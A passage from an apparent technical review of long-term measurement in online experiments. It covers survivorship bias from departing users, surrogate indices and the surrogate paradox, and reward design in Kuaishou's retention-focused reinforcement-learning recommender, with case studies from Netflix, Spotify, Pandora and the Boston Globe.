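They also applied the method to 600 WeChat tests that had run for more than three weeks on average, and treated each test's final result as the truth. Stopping as soon as the sample was large enough by the usual calculation would have detected 36% of the effective changes. Waiting until every kind of user was reasonably likely to have joined, and then weighting, would have detected 56%. False positives fell from 11.3% to 9.4%. Some of the improvement may come from waiting longer. The final results are also imperfect, because they leave out people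 who never visited during the test.

### Averages over active users

Many companies measure success per active user, which leaves out anyone who has stopped using the product. Suppose each arm of a test has 1,000 users. Half click four ads a month and half click one. The old version keeps everyone, for an average of 2.5 clicks. The new version drives away 200 of the people who click once and doesn't change how often anyone else clicks. Clicks per active user rise to almost 2.9, while total clicks fall from 2,500 to 2,300.

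Randomization makes the arms comparable only at the start, so comparing the users who remain can still mislead. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients die before their outcome is measured. *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* (Yang and Ding, 2018) explains that an effect on such an outcome is well defined only for patients who would survive under either treatment. Nobody can tell exactly who these patients are, since each receives only one treatment. Without strong assumptions, the data give only a range for the effect.

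*Causal Inference for All* (2026) describes another option, which is to assign a fixed value to outcomes after death. There is no obvious value for a dead person's quality-of-life score, but a company can count a departed user's clicks or payments as zero.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, apply this idea at Huawei. Their example is a streaming service that adds an advertisement between streams. Users click the new ads at first but later learn to ignore them, and some get annoyed and leave. The method estimates two quantities:

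- The long-term effect per active user is the difference in clicks that remains once users have got used to the ads. It excludes people who have left.
- The change in remaining lifetime value is the difference between the arms in the total clicks a user is expected to make before leaving.

For each arm, remaining lifetime value is

average over users of [sum over days of clicks × survival]

where survival is 1 while the user is active and 0 afterwards. If both arms end up with one click per active user per day, the long-term effect per active user is zero. But if 1,000 users are still active in one arm and 800 in the other, the second arm gets 20% fewer clicks every day.

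The method groups people by the date they entered the test and uses every group. To estimate the effect after five days of exposure, it compares the arms within each group on the day that group reaches five days, then averages the comparisons, giving more weight to the precise ones. It fits a curve to the effects at different lengths of exposure and takes the level where the curve flattens as the long-term effect. For lifetime value, it fits separate curves for clicks and survival in each arm, multiplies them day by day and adds up the results.

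Simionato and colleagues tried this on 14 days of click records from 41,768 users who had all received the same service. They added an artificial rise in clicks that faded over time, along with artificial departures that removed about a fifth of the treated users on average. The averages over 100 simulations were:

| Measure | Estimated effect of the new ads |
|---|---|
| Clicks per active user, first week | +0.32 |
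| Clicks per active user, long term | +0.02 |
| Remaining lifetime value | −0.70 |

A company that looked only at the first week would add the ads, and one that looked at the long-term effect per active user would see no harm in them. The lifetime value shows a loss, but its size isn't comparable with the other two figures because it is a total over many days.

The simulation shows that the method can detect a loss the researchers built in, but it doesn't show how often real ads cause such a loss. The "lifetime" total also covers only the 14 days of the simulated test. The loss would presumably be larger over a longer period, because the extra clicks had faded by then but the departed users would still be missing.

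### What a live test would have to record

To measure such a loss, a company has to keep counting users after they become inactive. It should keep every user in the arm they were first assigned to and record a zero for each period they are inactive. It should also assign new users at random as they join.

A basic check is to compare the number of users in each arm with the planned split. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the news site MSN in which increasing the number of rotating cards on a page from 12 to 16 seemed to reduce engagement. The arms had unexpectedly different numbers of users because some people had used the new version so heavily that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team fixed this, the result reversed. About 6% of Microsoft's tests had user counts that didn't match the planned split.

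The check can't detect a change that drives people away after their first visit, because the log already includes them. To detect such a change, the company needs to compare how many users are still active in each arm each week.

The internet radio service Pandora ran a test that could measure such departures. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analyzed almost 35 million listeners, some of whom heard more ads than others for 21 months. Pandora assigned new listeners at random too, and the analysis counted people who had stopped listening. Each additional ad per hour reduced total listening in the final month by about 2.1%. Goli and colleagues divided the decline into three parts:

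- 40% came from fewer people listening at all that month.
- 42% came from active listeners using the service on fewer days.
- 18% came from less listening on the days when people did use it.

Measuring hours per active listener would have missed the 40%, and measuring hours per active day would have captured only the 18%. These figures for active listeners may also be too low, because the people who mind ads most may have left first.

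The effect grew for 12 to 15 months, and a one-month test would have put it at about a third of its final size. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, that also took more than a year to show the full effect on listening. This is strong evidence that short tests can miss much of the harm from departures, but it doesn't confirm Ma's reversal, because more ads reduced listening from the beginning.

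To detect a reversal like Ma's, a company would also need departure rates for separate groups of users, or a test long enough for total active users to fall behind. In Ma's example that takes seven periods, or seven months if users decide monthly whether to renew.

Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that long tests also have problems, including survivorship bias, selection bias and unstable cookies, the small files by which a website recognizes a browser. Someone who deletes a cookie during a test looks like one user leaving and another arriving, and may be assigned to a different arm. Tracking people by account avoids this but restricts the test to people who log in.

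## Early measurements used in place of long-term outcomes

Few companies can wait a year for the result of every A/B test. Most rely on a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Medical researchers do the same when they measure cholesterol to test a drug for heart disease. A website's surrogate might be clicks or visits in the first week, and a chatbot's might be users' ratings of its answers. A surrogate leads to good decisions if the changes that raise it also raise the outcome, but they can fail to do so even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

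### The surrogacy condition and the surrogate index

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate in 1989. Once an analyst knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received must add nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, user characteristics, version) = P(outcome | surrogate, user characteristics)

Suppose a redesign affects whether people stay with a website only by changing how often they visit in the first week. Two similar users who each visited five times that week are then equally likely to stay, even if they saw different designs.

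A single measurement rarely captures everything a change does. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors therefore combine several into a surrogate index, the average long-term outcome of past users who had the same early measurements and characteristics. An analyst fits a model of the outcome to old records, in which the outcome is known, and applies it to everyone in the new test:

estimated long-term effect = average index under the new version − average index under the old version

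*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this estimate:

- Unconfounded assignment: the test assigns versions at random, at least among users with the same characteristics.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds for the early measurements taken together.
- Comparability: users with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same long-term outcomes in the old records as in the test.

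A company can guarantee random assignment but can't check surrogacy or comparability while the outcome is still missing. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes how comparability could fail at a newspaper. If only devoted subscribers read a certain section in the past, reading it predicted a long subscription. If an offer got less devoted subscribers to read the section, reading it would no longer predict that.

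### How a surrogate can rise while the outcome falls

Suppose a company wants to know how many users of its news app will stay for six months. In its old records, 60% of people who visited often in the first week stayed that long, compared with 20% of everyone else. The company tests a version of the app that sends more notifications, with 1,000 users in each group.

| Version | Frequent visitors | Share of them who stay | Other users | Share of them who stay | Predicted to stay | Actually stay |
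|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 60% | 500 | 20% | 400 | 400 |
| New | 600 | 48% | 400 | 18% | 440 | 360 |

The index predicts a gain of 40 users, but the new version loses 40. Part of the error comes from confounding. People who like the news visit often and also stay, so frequent visits are mostly a sign of interest. The notifications make 100 less interested people visit often, but their chance of staying is still 20%. If that were the only effect, 400 users would stay, as before. But the notifications also annoy people, and one in ten of those who would have stayed leaves. The number of first-week visits doesn't capture this annoyance.

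A change can improve an early measurement that predicts a better long-term outcome, yet make that outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), adding more early measurements makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect of a change. An app that sends notifications could, for example, add the share of users who switch them off. But extra measurements don't necessarily remove confounding, which can produce the paradox even when the measurements capture the whole effect.

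Yang and colleagues warn that when there is confounding, comparing the outcomes of frequent visitors in the two arms is not a valid test for effects that bypass the surrogate. In the example, even if the notifications annoyed nobody, 53% of frequent visitors would stay under the new version and 60% under the old one, because the new version's frequent visitors include the 100 less interested people. The notifications would appear to drive people away even though they had no effect on who stays.

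A company that only has to choose between versions needs only a weaker assumption. Yang and colleagues prove that an index still identifies the best option for each kind of user if every difference it predicts between options has the right sign. For example, an index that doubled every effect would be a poor forecast but would lead to the same decisions as an accurate one.

### How often early and late results agree

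In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared early and late results in 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms. The tests had 1,098 arms, each compared with a control group. The outcome was a daily measurement averaged over 63 days, and the surrogate index predicted it from the first 14 days of the same measurement. They fitted the index either to the same members' records from before the test or to another test of a similar kind.

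The index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Two further figures assume that Netflix would launch every version with a statistically significant gain:

- The precision was 79%: of the arms that the index would have launched, 79% also had a significant gain over the full 63 days.
- The recall was 65%: of the arms with a significant gain over the full 63 days, the index would have launched 65%.

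The index would not have launched any arm that turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed with 79% of them. The paper also reports that about 86.5% of the index's results were not significant. With those two shares, agreement could be at most about 92.5%, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly wrong. The comparison also favours the index because the 63-day average includes the 14 days that the index uses.

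The missed gains may not matter much if shorter tests let a company try more ideas. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to get the same total gain, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues assume that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones and that their effects would add together.

Participants at the industry workshop thought that effects rarely change sign after a test, and evidence from other companies supports this. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Workshop participants suspected that the published literature exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting papers. Effects more often change in size. At Pinterest, a notification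 badge initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size.

Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same metric. An early reading works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, because a short test records few of them. It also works poorly for radical changes, and for revenue when a company can raise it quickly at the expense of engagement.

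Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little systematic public evidence on reversals. Companies seldom run long tests, and they stop obviously bad changes early. The long tests therefore include few very harmful changes, so it is hard to know how well surrogates would predict serious long-term harm.

### Cases in which the effect reversed

The workshop participants named three kinds of change that are more likely to lead to reversals. The first is a change to how a system judges the quality or relevance of content. The second is heavy monetization in games, which raises revenue at first but drives players away. The third is a change to pricing, because a short test can cover an unrepresentative mix of early and last-minute bookings, as has happened at Airbnb.

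When Facebook tested sending people only a few, more relevant notifications, they spent less time on Facebook at first. According to the company's account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the team kept the test running for a year because it expected people to use the app more if they were more satisfied. Usage slowly recovered, and after a year people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the comparison group. A decision based on the first weeks would have kept the extra notifications.

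A second Facebook test removed some quality filters from post ranking for a random group of users. The filters against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, had the most effect. After a month, the group without the filters was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. Facebook presumably kept changing its filters during those two years, so the later comparison may reflect a series of changes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) traces the one-month result to an internal document and the two-year result to a 2023 book.

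YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group that still had the old ranking. Cunningham and colleagues also describe YouTube's 2012 decision to rank by both clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. Clicks fell in the short term, but the company reported higher retention in the long term.

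Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant for some users. These users put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that used the number of searches as its surrogate could have mistaken this extra effort for success.

In these cases, the early measurement counted activity that the product had prompted with a notification, a tempting headline or a failed search. Later, how often people chose to return showed whether they found the product worth using. The early measurements may have been accurate when they were taken, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the effects would last.

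Most of these accounts are short, and some come from the companies themselves. They show that reversals happen, but not how often. The Netflix study couldn't have detected a reversal that takes a year, because its comparison ended after 63 days.

### Learning a surrogate from past records

Companies usually fit a surrogate index to ordinary usage records, in which users' early behaviour was not randomly assigned. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily in both the first week and the sixth month, even if their early use has no effect on their later use.

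The Pandora advertising experiment provides a check on such records because it used random assignment to measure the true effect of additional ads. Researchers also estimated that effect without the random assignment, using repeated measurements of the same listeners, detailed controls and instrumental variables (outside influences that change how many ads people hear without affecting their listening in any other way). According to Sigerson and colleagues, these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

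Most workshop participants therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments. An analyst would compare each experiment's effect on, say, clicks with its effect on long-term retention. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are early measurements in the index, and many companies have not run that many.

Even with enough experiments, chance differences between groups can create a false relationship between effects on clicks and effects on retention. Suppose an analyst randomly divides the users from an old test into two new groups, so there is no true effect. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will have both more clicks and higher retention. Over many such sham tests, the apparent effects on clicks and retention will be strongly correlated. One remedy is to randomly split the users of each real test into two halves and measure the effect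 on clicks in one and the effect on retention in the other, so that the chance differences are unrelated.

### Spotify's forecasts for new podcasts

A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the rewards. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses one to recommend new podcasts on Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after discovering it. A system that waits for the full reward learns nothing about a new show for two months.

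*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019), an earlier approach to such delays, added an early signal to the forecast, such as whether a customer reads a third of an e-book within 24 hours. Its most accurate model was designed to cope with an uninformative early signal.

Spotify's method uses all the daily signals received so far. It learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to listening on later days, and then updates its forecast for a new show as data arrive. With a single early period, the update would be

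forecast = usual total + C/(B + W/n) × (observed early days − usual early days)

Here n is the number of listeners observed, B is the variance of early listening between shows, W is the variance of early listening between listeners of the same show, and C is the covariance between a show's early listening and its total listening.

Suppose a typical show gets 4 days of listening per person, 2 of them in the first ten days, with B = 0.3, W = 3 and C = 0.6. A new show averages 3 days in its first ten. If that average comes from 10 listeners, the forecast rises from 4 days to 5. With 1,000 listeners it rises to almost 6, because a one-day difference across that many people is unlikely to be chance. The calculation also gives the uncertainty of the forecast.

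The bandit uses this uncertainty through Thompson sampling. For each show, it draws a random value from the forecast's plausible range, then recommends the show with the highest value. A show with few listeners has a wide range, so it can draw a high value and be recommended, which gives the bandit more data about it. Like survival analysis, the forecast uses incomplete records.

McDonald and colleagues learned these relationships from 200 shows released in late 2021 and tested their bandit on 200 released in early 2022. With enough listeners, the first eight days explained half of the variation in average reward between the older shows, and the first month explained 95%. They then simulated 180 days of recommendations using real listening records. One competing bandit used only whether people came back the day after discovering a show. It did about as well as their bandit for a month, then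 stopped improving because it settled on a few inferior shows. Another learned only from complete records, so it had no data for the first two months. Their bandit performed almost as well as an unrealistic version that received every outcome immediately.

In an expanded version of *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) found that forecasting lost most of its advantage over waiting for the long-term outcome when the forecast didn't start from the patterns of older shows. The method therefore depends on new shows resembling old ones, which is a form of the comparability assumption.

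They also report a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. The system ranked podcasts on one shelf of the app's home page by

score = chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening in the next 60

In the control group, the estimate of listening days used only discoveries that were at least 60 days old, and new shows got a fixed default. In the treatment group, the estimate also used partial records. The table gives the changes per recommendation shown.

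| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | nearly 30% more | slightly fewer |
| Days of listening within 60 days | over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening within 60 days | over 50% more | over 10% more |

The number of recommendations stayed about the same, so the improvement came from choosing better shows for each listener. Total discoveries fell slightly, so the change would have been rejected if judged by discoveries alone. Spotify later introduced the method for all users.

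The A/B test is strong evidence that partial records improve the forecasts. The deployed system ranked shows by their average forecast and did no deliberate exploration, so the experiment didn't test Thompson sampling. The results also count only listening that followed directly from a recommendation on the shelf, and some of that may have replaced other listening on Spotify.

### The Boston Globe's discounts

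Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount, aiming to maximize revenue over three years. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers. Subscribers with a high predicted risk of leaving were more likely to get the discount, but no one was certain to get it or certain not to. Because the researchers knew each subscriber's chance of getting the discount, they could correct for the uneven assignment.

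The index predicted three-year revenue from what subscribers paid and which sections they read during the first six months. An algorithm then identified which kinds of subscriber would bring in more revenue with a discount. It selected 21% of subscribers, for a predicted gain of $40 per subscriber across the whole group (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). Some of those selected had a very low risk of leaving, so a churn model that ranked people by risk would have missed them.

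A second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers. The researchers used the first results to choose whom to treat, but kept some randomness to keep learning. They divided 5,688 people among a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and four discounts. The best plan according to the index gave about a quarter of subscribers nothing, a quarter only the email, and nearly everyone else one of the two smallest discounts. Its predicted gain was $30 per subscriber. Yang and colleagues put the total gain from both experiments at $4–5 million over three years, a figure predicted from the index rather than measured from revenue.

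To check the method, the researchers compared the index with actual revenue 18 months after the first experiment. The plan based on six months of surrogates earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than a plan based on actual 18-month revenue. The confidence interval ran from $24 less to $5 more, so the test rules out a large loss but doesn't show that the plans were equally good. The two plans matched for 72% of subscribers.

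The length of the early period mattered. An index based on only the first month did not produce a plan detectably better than offering no discounts. The discount lasted eight weeks, so after one month nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up. Plans that maximized revenue over the first one to six months also failed to beat offering no discounts. The discount immediately costs the newspaper about $15.50 per subscriber, while much of the revenue from people who stay longer arrives after the early period has ended.

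### Optimizing a surrogate repeatedly

A surrogate that is reliable for judging ordinary changes can fail when a company searches for the changes that raise it most. Suppose a company has 100 possible changes. Ninety of them each raise both the surrogate and the long-term outcome by one unit. The other ten are gimmicks that each raise the surrogate by three units and lower the outcome by one. The surrogate and the outcome move in the same direction for 90% of the changes, and launching all 100 would raise the outcome by 80 units. But if the company launches only the ten changes that raise the surrogate most, it launches the ten gimmicks and lowers the outcome by 10 units.

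The agreement that Netflix measured therefore applies to the kinds of change its staff had chosen to test. It could be lower for changes that an algorithm finds by searching for a higher score. One workshop participant gave the example that engagement on day 7 might predict engagement on day 60 in past experiments, but a team could break that relationship by sending a notification every seven days to raise the day-7 figure.

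Repeated selection also favours lucky results, because even without gimmicks the version with the highest measured score often owes part of that score to chance. This is known as the winner's curse. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, propose judging a surrogate by the total long-term gain from all the decisions it would have led to. To remove the winner's curse, they choose the winner using some of the users in each test and measure the gain on the others. In a study of 123 past Netflix tests, a new decision rule would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted it. Judged by total gain, the surrogate in the example above would score −10 for picking the top ten, even though it has the right sign 90% of the time.

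Personalized systems make separate choices for different groups of users, so a surrogate also has to work within each group. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 tests with data from a video app. Early measurements led to the right overall decision in 97% of the tests, but the early effect within a user group had the opposite sign from the overall long-term effect in 68% of cases. This is weak evidence of real differences between groups, because the app's 7,176 users were spread over many comparisons and some of the opposite signs are probably due to chance.

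The standard surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended, such as an eight-week discount. A permanent change, such as a new ranking algorithm, continues to affect users after the test, and the early measurements can't capture those later effects. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the test to learn how early measurements in one period lead to those in the next while the change is in place, then forecasts later periods one at a time. In two WeChat experiments with over a million users each, this reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts. The method assumes that the relationship between one period and the next stays the same, which becomes less likely if the company keeps changing the product to raise the same measurements.

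A company can find out whether a surrogate still works by continuing some tests until the long-term outcome is known. The workshop participants considered at least a few such tests essential. Results from one kind of change may not apply to another, and results can become outdated. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that subscribers' responses had changed between their two experiments, and used only the second to plan future offers.

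How soon a company can correct a bad surrogate depends on the feedback delay. At Spotify, the complete record of each podcast discovery arrives after two months, and a forecast is then no longer needed. *The Boston Globe* began its second experiment 11 months after the first, about two years before it could measure the first experiment's three-year revenue.

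## A video app that trains its recommender to bring users back sooner

A company can also train a recommender directly on return visits instead of an early surrogate. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses reinforcement learning to shorten the time before each user next opens the app. A user who leaves for good has no next visit, so the reward for their last session never arrives.

### Clicks before a departure

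*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simpler model of how a recommender can go wrong by ignoring departures. The system recommends items one at a time from several categories. The user clicks with probability P, and each click earns the system one unit of reward. A user who doesn't click leaves forever with probability L and otherwise waits for the next recommendation. Unlike in a standard bandit problem, the system's choices affect how long each user stays as well as the rewards.

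Let V be the expected number of clicks from a user who always gets the same category. Then

V = P(1 + V) + (1 − P)(1 − L)V

The first term covers a click, after which the user is in the same position as before. The second covers a user who doesn't click but stays. A user who leaves adds nothing. Solving for V gives

V = P/((1 − P)L)

Suppose an app can recommend either prank videos or cooking videos:

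| Category | Chance of a click (P) | Chance of leaving after no click (L) | Expected recommendations before departure | Expected clicks before departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pranks | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Cooking | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |

A system that maximized the click rate would choose pranks and get a sixth of the clicks.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if all users are alike, the best policy is to always recommend the category with the highest V. Their algorithm isn't given P or L in advance. For each new user, it picks the category with the highest plausible average clicks per user given the data so far, recommends only that category for the whole stay, and records the total clicks. Its total loss of clicks relative to the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so the loss per user shrinks towards zero.

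When users differ, sticking to one category may no longer be best. In another of their examples, everyone leaves after the first recommendation they don't click. Type X users, who make up 40% of the total, click on 50% of category 1 recommendations and 40% of category 2 recommendations. Type Y users click on 28% and 39%, respectively. The system can't observe anyone's type, and category 2 is the better opening choice. But type X users are slightly more likely to click on it, so their share of the remaining users grows. Because they prefer category 1, the best policy switches to it at about the seventh recommendation.

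The switch gains only about 0.00001 clicks per user, because fewer than one user in 250 stays that long. But a system that never switches loses that amount per user, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of users. For two user types and two categories, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that an algorithm can avoid this proportional growth by choosing from a short list of policies that switch at most once. They leave open cases with more categories, or with users of different types who sometimes stay after not clicking.

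The algorithm also learns of each departure immediately, which a real app cannot do. In an app's log, closing the app for the last time looks the same as closing it for an hour.

### Kuaishou's penalty for long absences

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe Kuaishou's system, called RLUR. A session begins when a user opens the app and ends when they leave it. Within a session, the app repeatedly requests videos, and each request is one step for the learner:

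1. The learner receives the state, which includes the user's age, gender and location, their recent viewing, and features of the candidate videos.
2. Its action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4.
3. For every candidate video, other models have already predicted watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results and shows the six videos with the highest totals.
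4. The user watches, and the system records the watch time and other reactions.
5. When the user next opens the app, the system measures the absence and assigns it to the last request of the previous session. All earlier requests in that session get zero.

The learner therefore doesn't choose videos directly. It can, for example, give predicted follows more influence and predicted watch time less for a certain kind of user. Its main goal is to minimize

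absence₁ + γ × absence₂ + γ² × absence₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the discount applies only between sessions. If it applied at every request, a session of 50 requests would cut the weight of the absence that follows to 8%. It would also favour dragging sessions out, because a penalty counts for less the later it comes.

Much of the variation in absences has nothing to do with recommendations. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *AURO*, found that on a large short-video platform the average chance of returning the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each absence by a prediction:

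penalty = actual absence/predicted absence, up to a maximum of 3

To predict how long a user will stay away, the app starts with a threshold that 60% of absences fall below. A classifier estimates the chance that the user will stay away longer than the threshold, and the predicted absence is that chance times the threshold. With a threshold of 20 hours, a user with a 40% chance of staying away longer has a predicted absence of 8 hours. This is a lower limit on the user's average absence, since it counts the longer absences as exactly 20 hours and the shorter ones as zero.

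Very active users return soon whatever the app shows them, and their data could dominate the training. Kuaishou therefore trains one policy for them and another for less active users.

The penalty arrives only once per session, so Cai and colleagues add an immediate reward at every request. This reward is watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, with a bonus for unfamiliar viewing histories to encourage exploration. They justify adding it by noting that immediate reactions are associated with sooner returns. Two networks, called critics, estimate future rewards and penalties, one for the absence penalties and the other for the immediate rewards. The policy is trained on both estimates, each with a weight of 1.

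Even with equal weights, watch time could have far more influence on the policy than return visits. Six videos watched for 20 seconds each add 120 to the immediate reward, while the absence penalty for a whole session is at most 3. Kuaishou might rescale these numbers to correct for this, but Cai and colleagues don't mention it.

Feedback delay is also a problem because the policy keeps changing while users are away. Most absences last several hours, and some last days. The training method therefore tries to reduce the influence of actions from policies too different from the current one.

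### Results in simulation and in the app

Cai and colleagues first compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method and TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a simulator built from Kuaishou's viewing records. The cross-entropy method, a common way to tune ranking weights, tries many sets of weights and keeps refining the best ones. The basic versions of RLUR learn only from absences.

| Method | Average absence (days) | Next-day retention |
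|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Basic RLUR, counting only the next absence | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Basic RLUR, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Counting later absences helped, and the additional techniques helped more.

In the live app, they randomly divided users between RLUR and the cross-entropy method. The difference grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off at these values:

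- App opens rose by 0.45%.
- Daily users rose by 0.2%.
- Next-day retention rose by 0.053%.
- Seventh-day retention rose by 0.063%.

These effects are small but well above the thresholds Cai and colleagues give for statistical significance on such a large platform, which are 0.1% for daily users and 0.01% for retention. A test lasting the usual few weeks would have missed most of the gain. App opens rose more than twice as much as daily users, so part of the increase in opens came from people opening the app more times a day.

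Xue and colleagues later tested a successor against RLUR for two weeks, with about 25 million active users. The successor adapts faster when users' behaviour changes, but its reward is still based on the time until the next visit. It raised the seven-day return rate by a further 0.014%.

### The missing penalty for users who never return

Cai and colleagues state that the system receives the penalty for a session when the user opens the app again. They don't say how long the system waits for a user who never returns, whether it trains on sessions with no return, or what future it assumes for someone who has left. How these users affect the recommender depends on those choices by Kuaishou's engineers.

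If they leave these sessions out, the learner trains only on the absences of people who came back, and this informative censoring causes survivorship bias. Suppose that under one set of weights 900 users return after an average of 20 hours and another 100 return after an average of 60 hours, for an overall average of 24 hours. A second set of weights drives the 100 slower users away and changes nothing else. The average recorded absence falls to 20 hours, so the second set looks better.

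The engineers could instead wait for some period and then record the maximum penalty of 3. The result would then depend on what the learner assumes comes next:

- If the learner treats the departure as the end of the interaction, the total penalty is 3. A user who keeps returning exactly when predicted costs 1 per session, or 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. Losing the user would look better than keeping them.
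- If the learner goes on charging 3 for each session that would have followed, a departure costs 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60, and keeping the user looks better.

As in the earlier example with negative ratings, adding zero after a departure rewards the learner for driving people away.

The immediate rewards favor keeping users, because a departed user produces no more watch time. If watch time dominates the training, this incentive probably outweighs any benefit from driving people away. Daily users and seventh-day retention both rose in the live test, which is also reassuring. But the test doesn't show how many people left for good, because more visits from some users could hide departures by others.

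The cap also creates a milder problem for users who come back. With a threshold of 20 hours, the predicted absence can't exceed 20 hours, so every absence of 60 hours or more gets the full penalty. For a very active user with a predicted absence of 2 hours, the penalty reaches its maximum after 6 hours. The cap keeps a few very long absences from dominating the training, but it also means that training doesn't favor a return after a week over a return after a year.

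The simulation couldn't have exposed these problems, because every simulated user returned within ten days. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a published simulator based on Kuaishou data, uses the same limit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues justify it by noting that almost no recorded returns came after the tenth day, though they also mention that less active users may return after several weeks. A distribution of recorded returns doesn't measure how many people never returned.

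The data also came mostly from established users. According to the appendix to *KuaiSim*, nearly all the accounts were more than two years old. The researchers who collected the data inserted random videos into the recommendations of over 200,000 people, then kept only the 27,285 who had seen at least ten of those videos, so people who left quickly had little chance of being included.

Survival analysis can use ongoing absences as well as completed ones. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (Grob, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) does this to predict when shoppers will return to the website of the retailer ASOS.

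A simpler option is to reward a return within a fixed window, such as seven days. After the week ends, every user has a label, including those who have left for good. The learner would have to wait a week for each label, and a return on day one would earn the same reward as a return on day six.

### Rewarding the reciprocal of an absence

Another solution is to make the reward positive. Zou, Song and colleagues proposed a reward proportional to 1/absence in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019). Liu, Xue and colleagues use the same reciprocal in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024), which presents a method developed partly at Kuaishou. The reward approaches zero as the absence gets longer, so a user leaving can't produce a higher reward than a user returning.

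Using the reciprocal of the absence as the reward gives most of the weight to people who already visit often. With absences measured in days, the reward is 2 for a return after half a day, 1 after one day and 0.1 after ten days. Bringing a daily visitor back half a day sooner therefore adds ten times as much to the session's reward as bringing someone back after ten days when they would otherwise have left forever.

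Liu and colleagues also want to know which recommendations in a session led to the return. They treat the session as a path through a series of states and train the system to produce sessions with a probability proportional to

(1/absence) × exp(α × sum of immediate rewards)

where α sets the importance of reactions such as clicks and watch time. A network estimates the "flow" through each state, meaning how likely a session is to pass through it. Training makes the flow leaving one state match the flow arriving at the next, after an adjustment for the immediate reward. At the end of the session, the flow has to match the reward for the return visit, and the matching passes that reward back to the earlier recommendations.

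This method still needs a rule for users who don't return. The training formula takes the logarithm of the reward, so a reward of zero for these users would produce minus infinity. Liu and colleagues include a constant to reduce the variance of the reward, which could also keep the logarithm finite, but they don't specify what reward these users get or when they get it.

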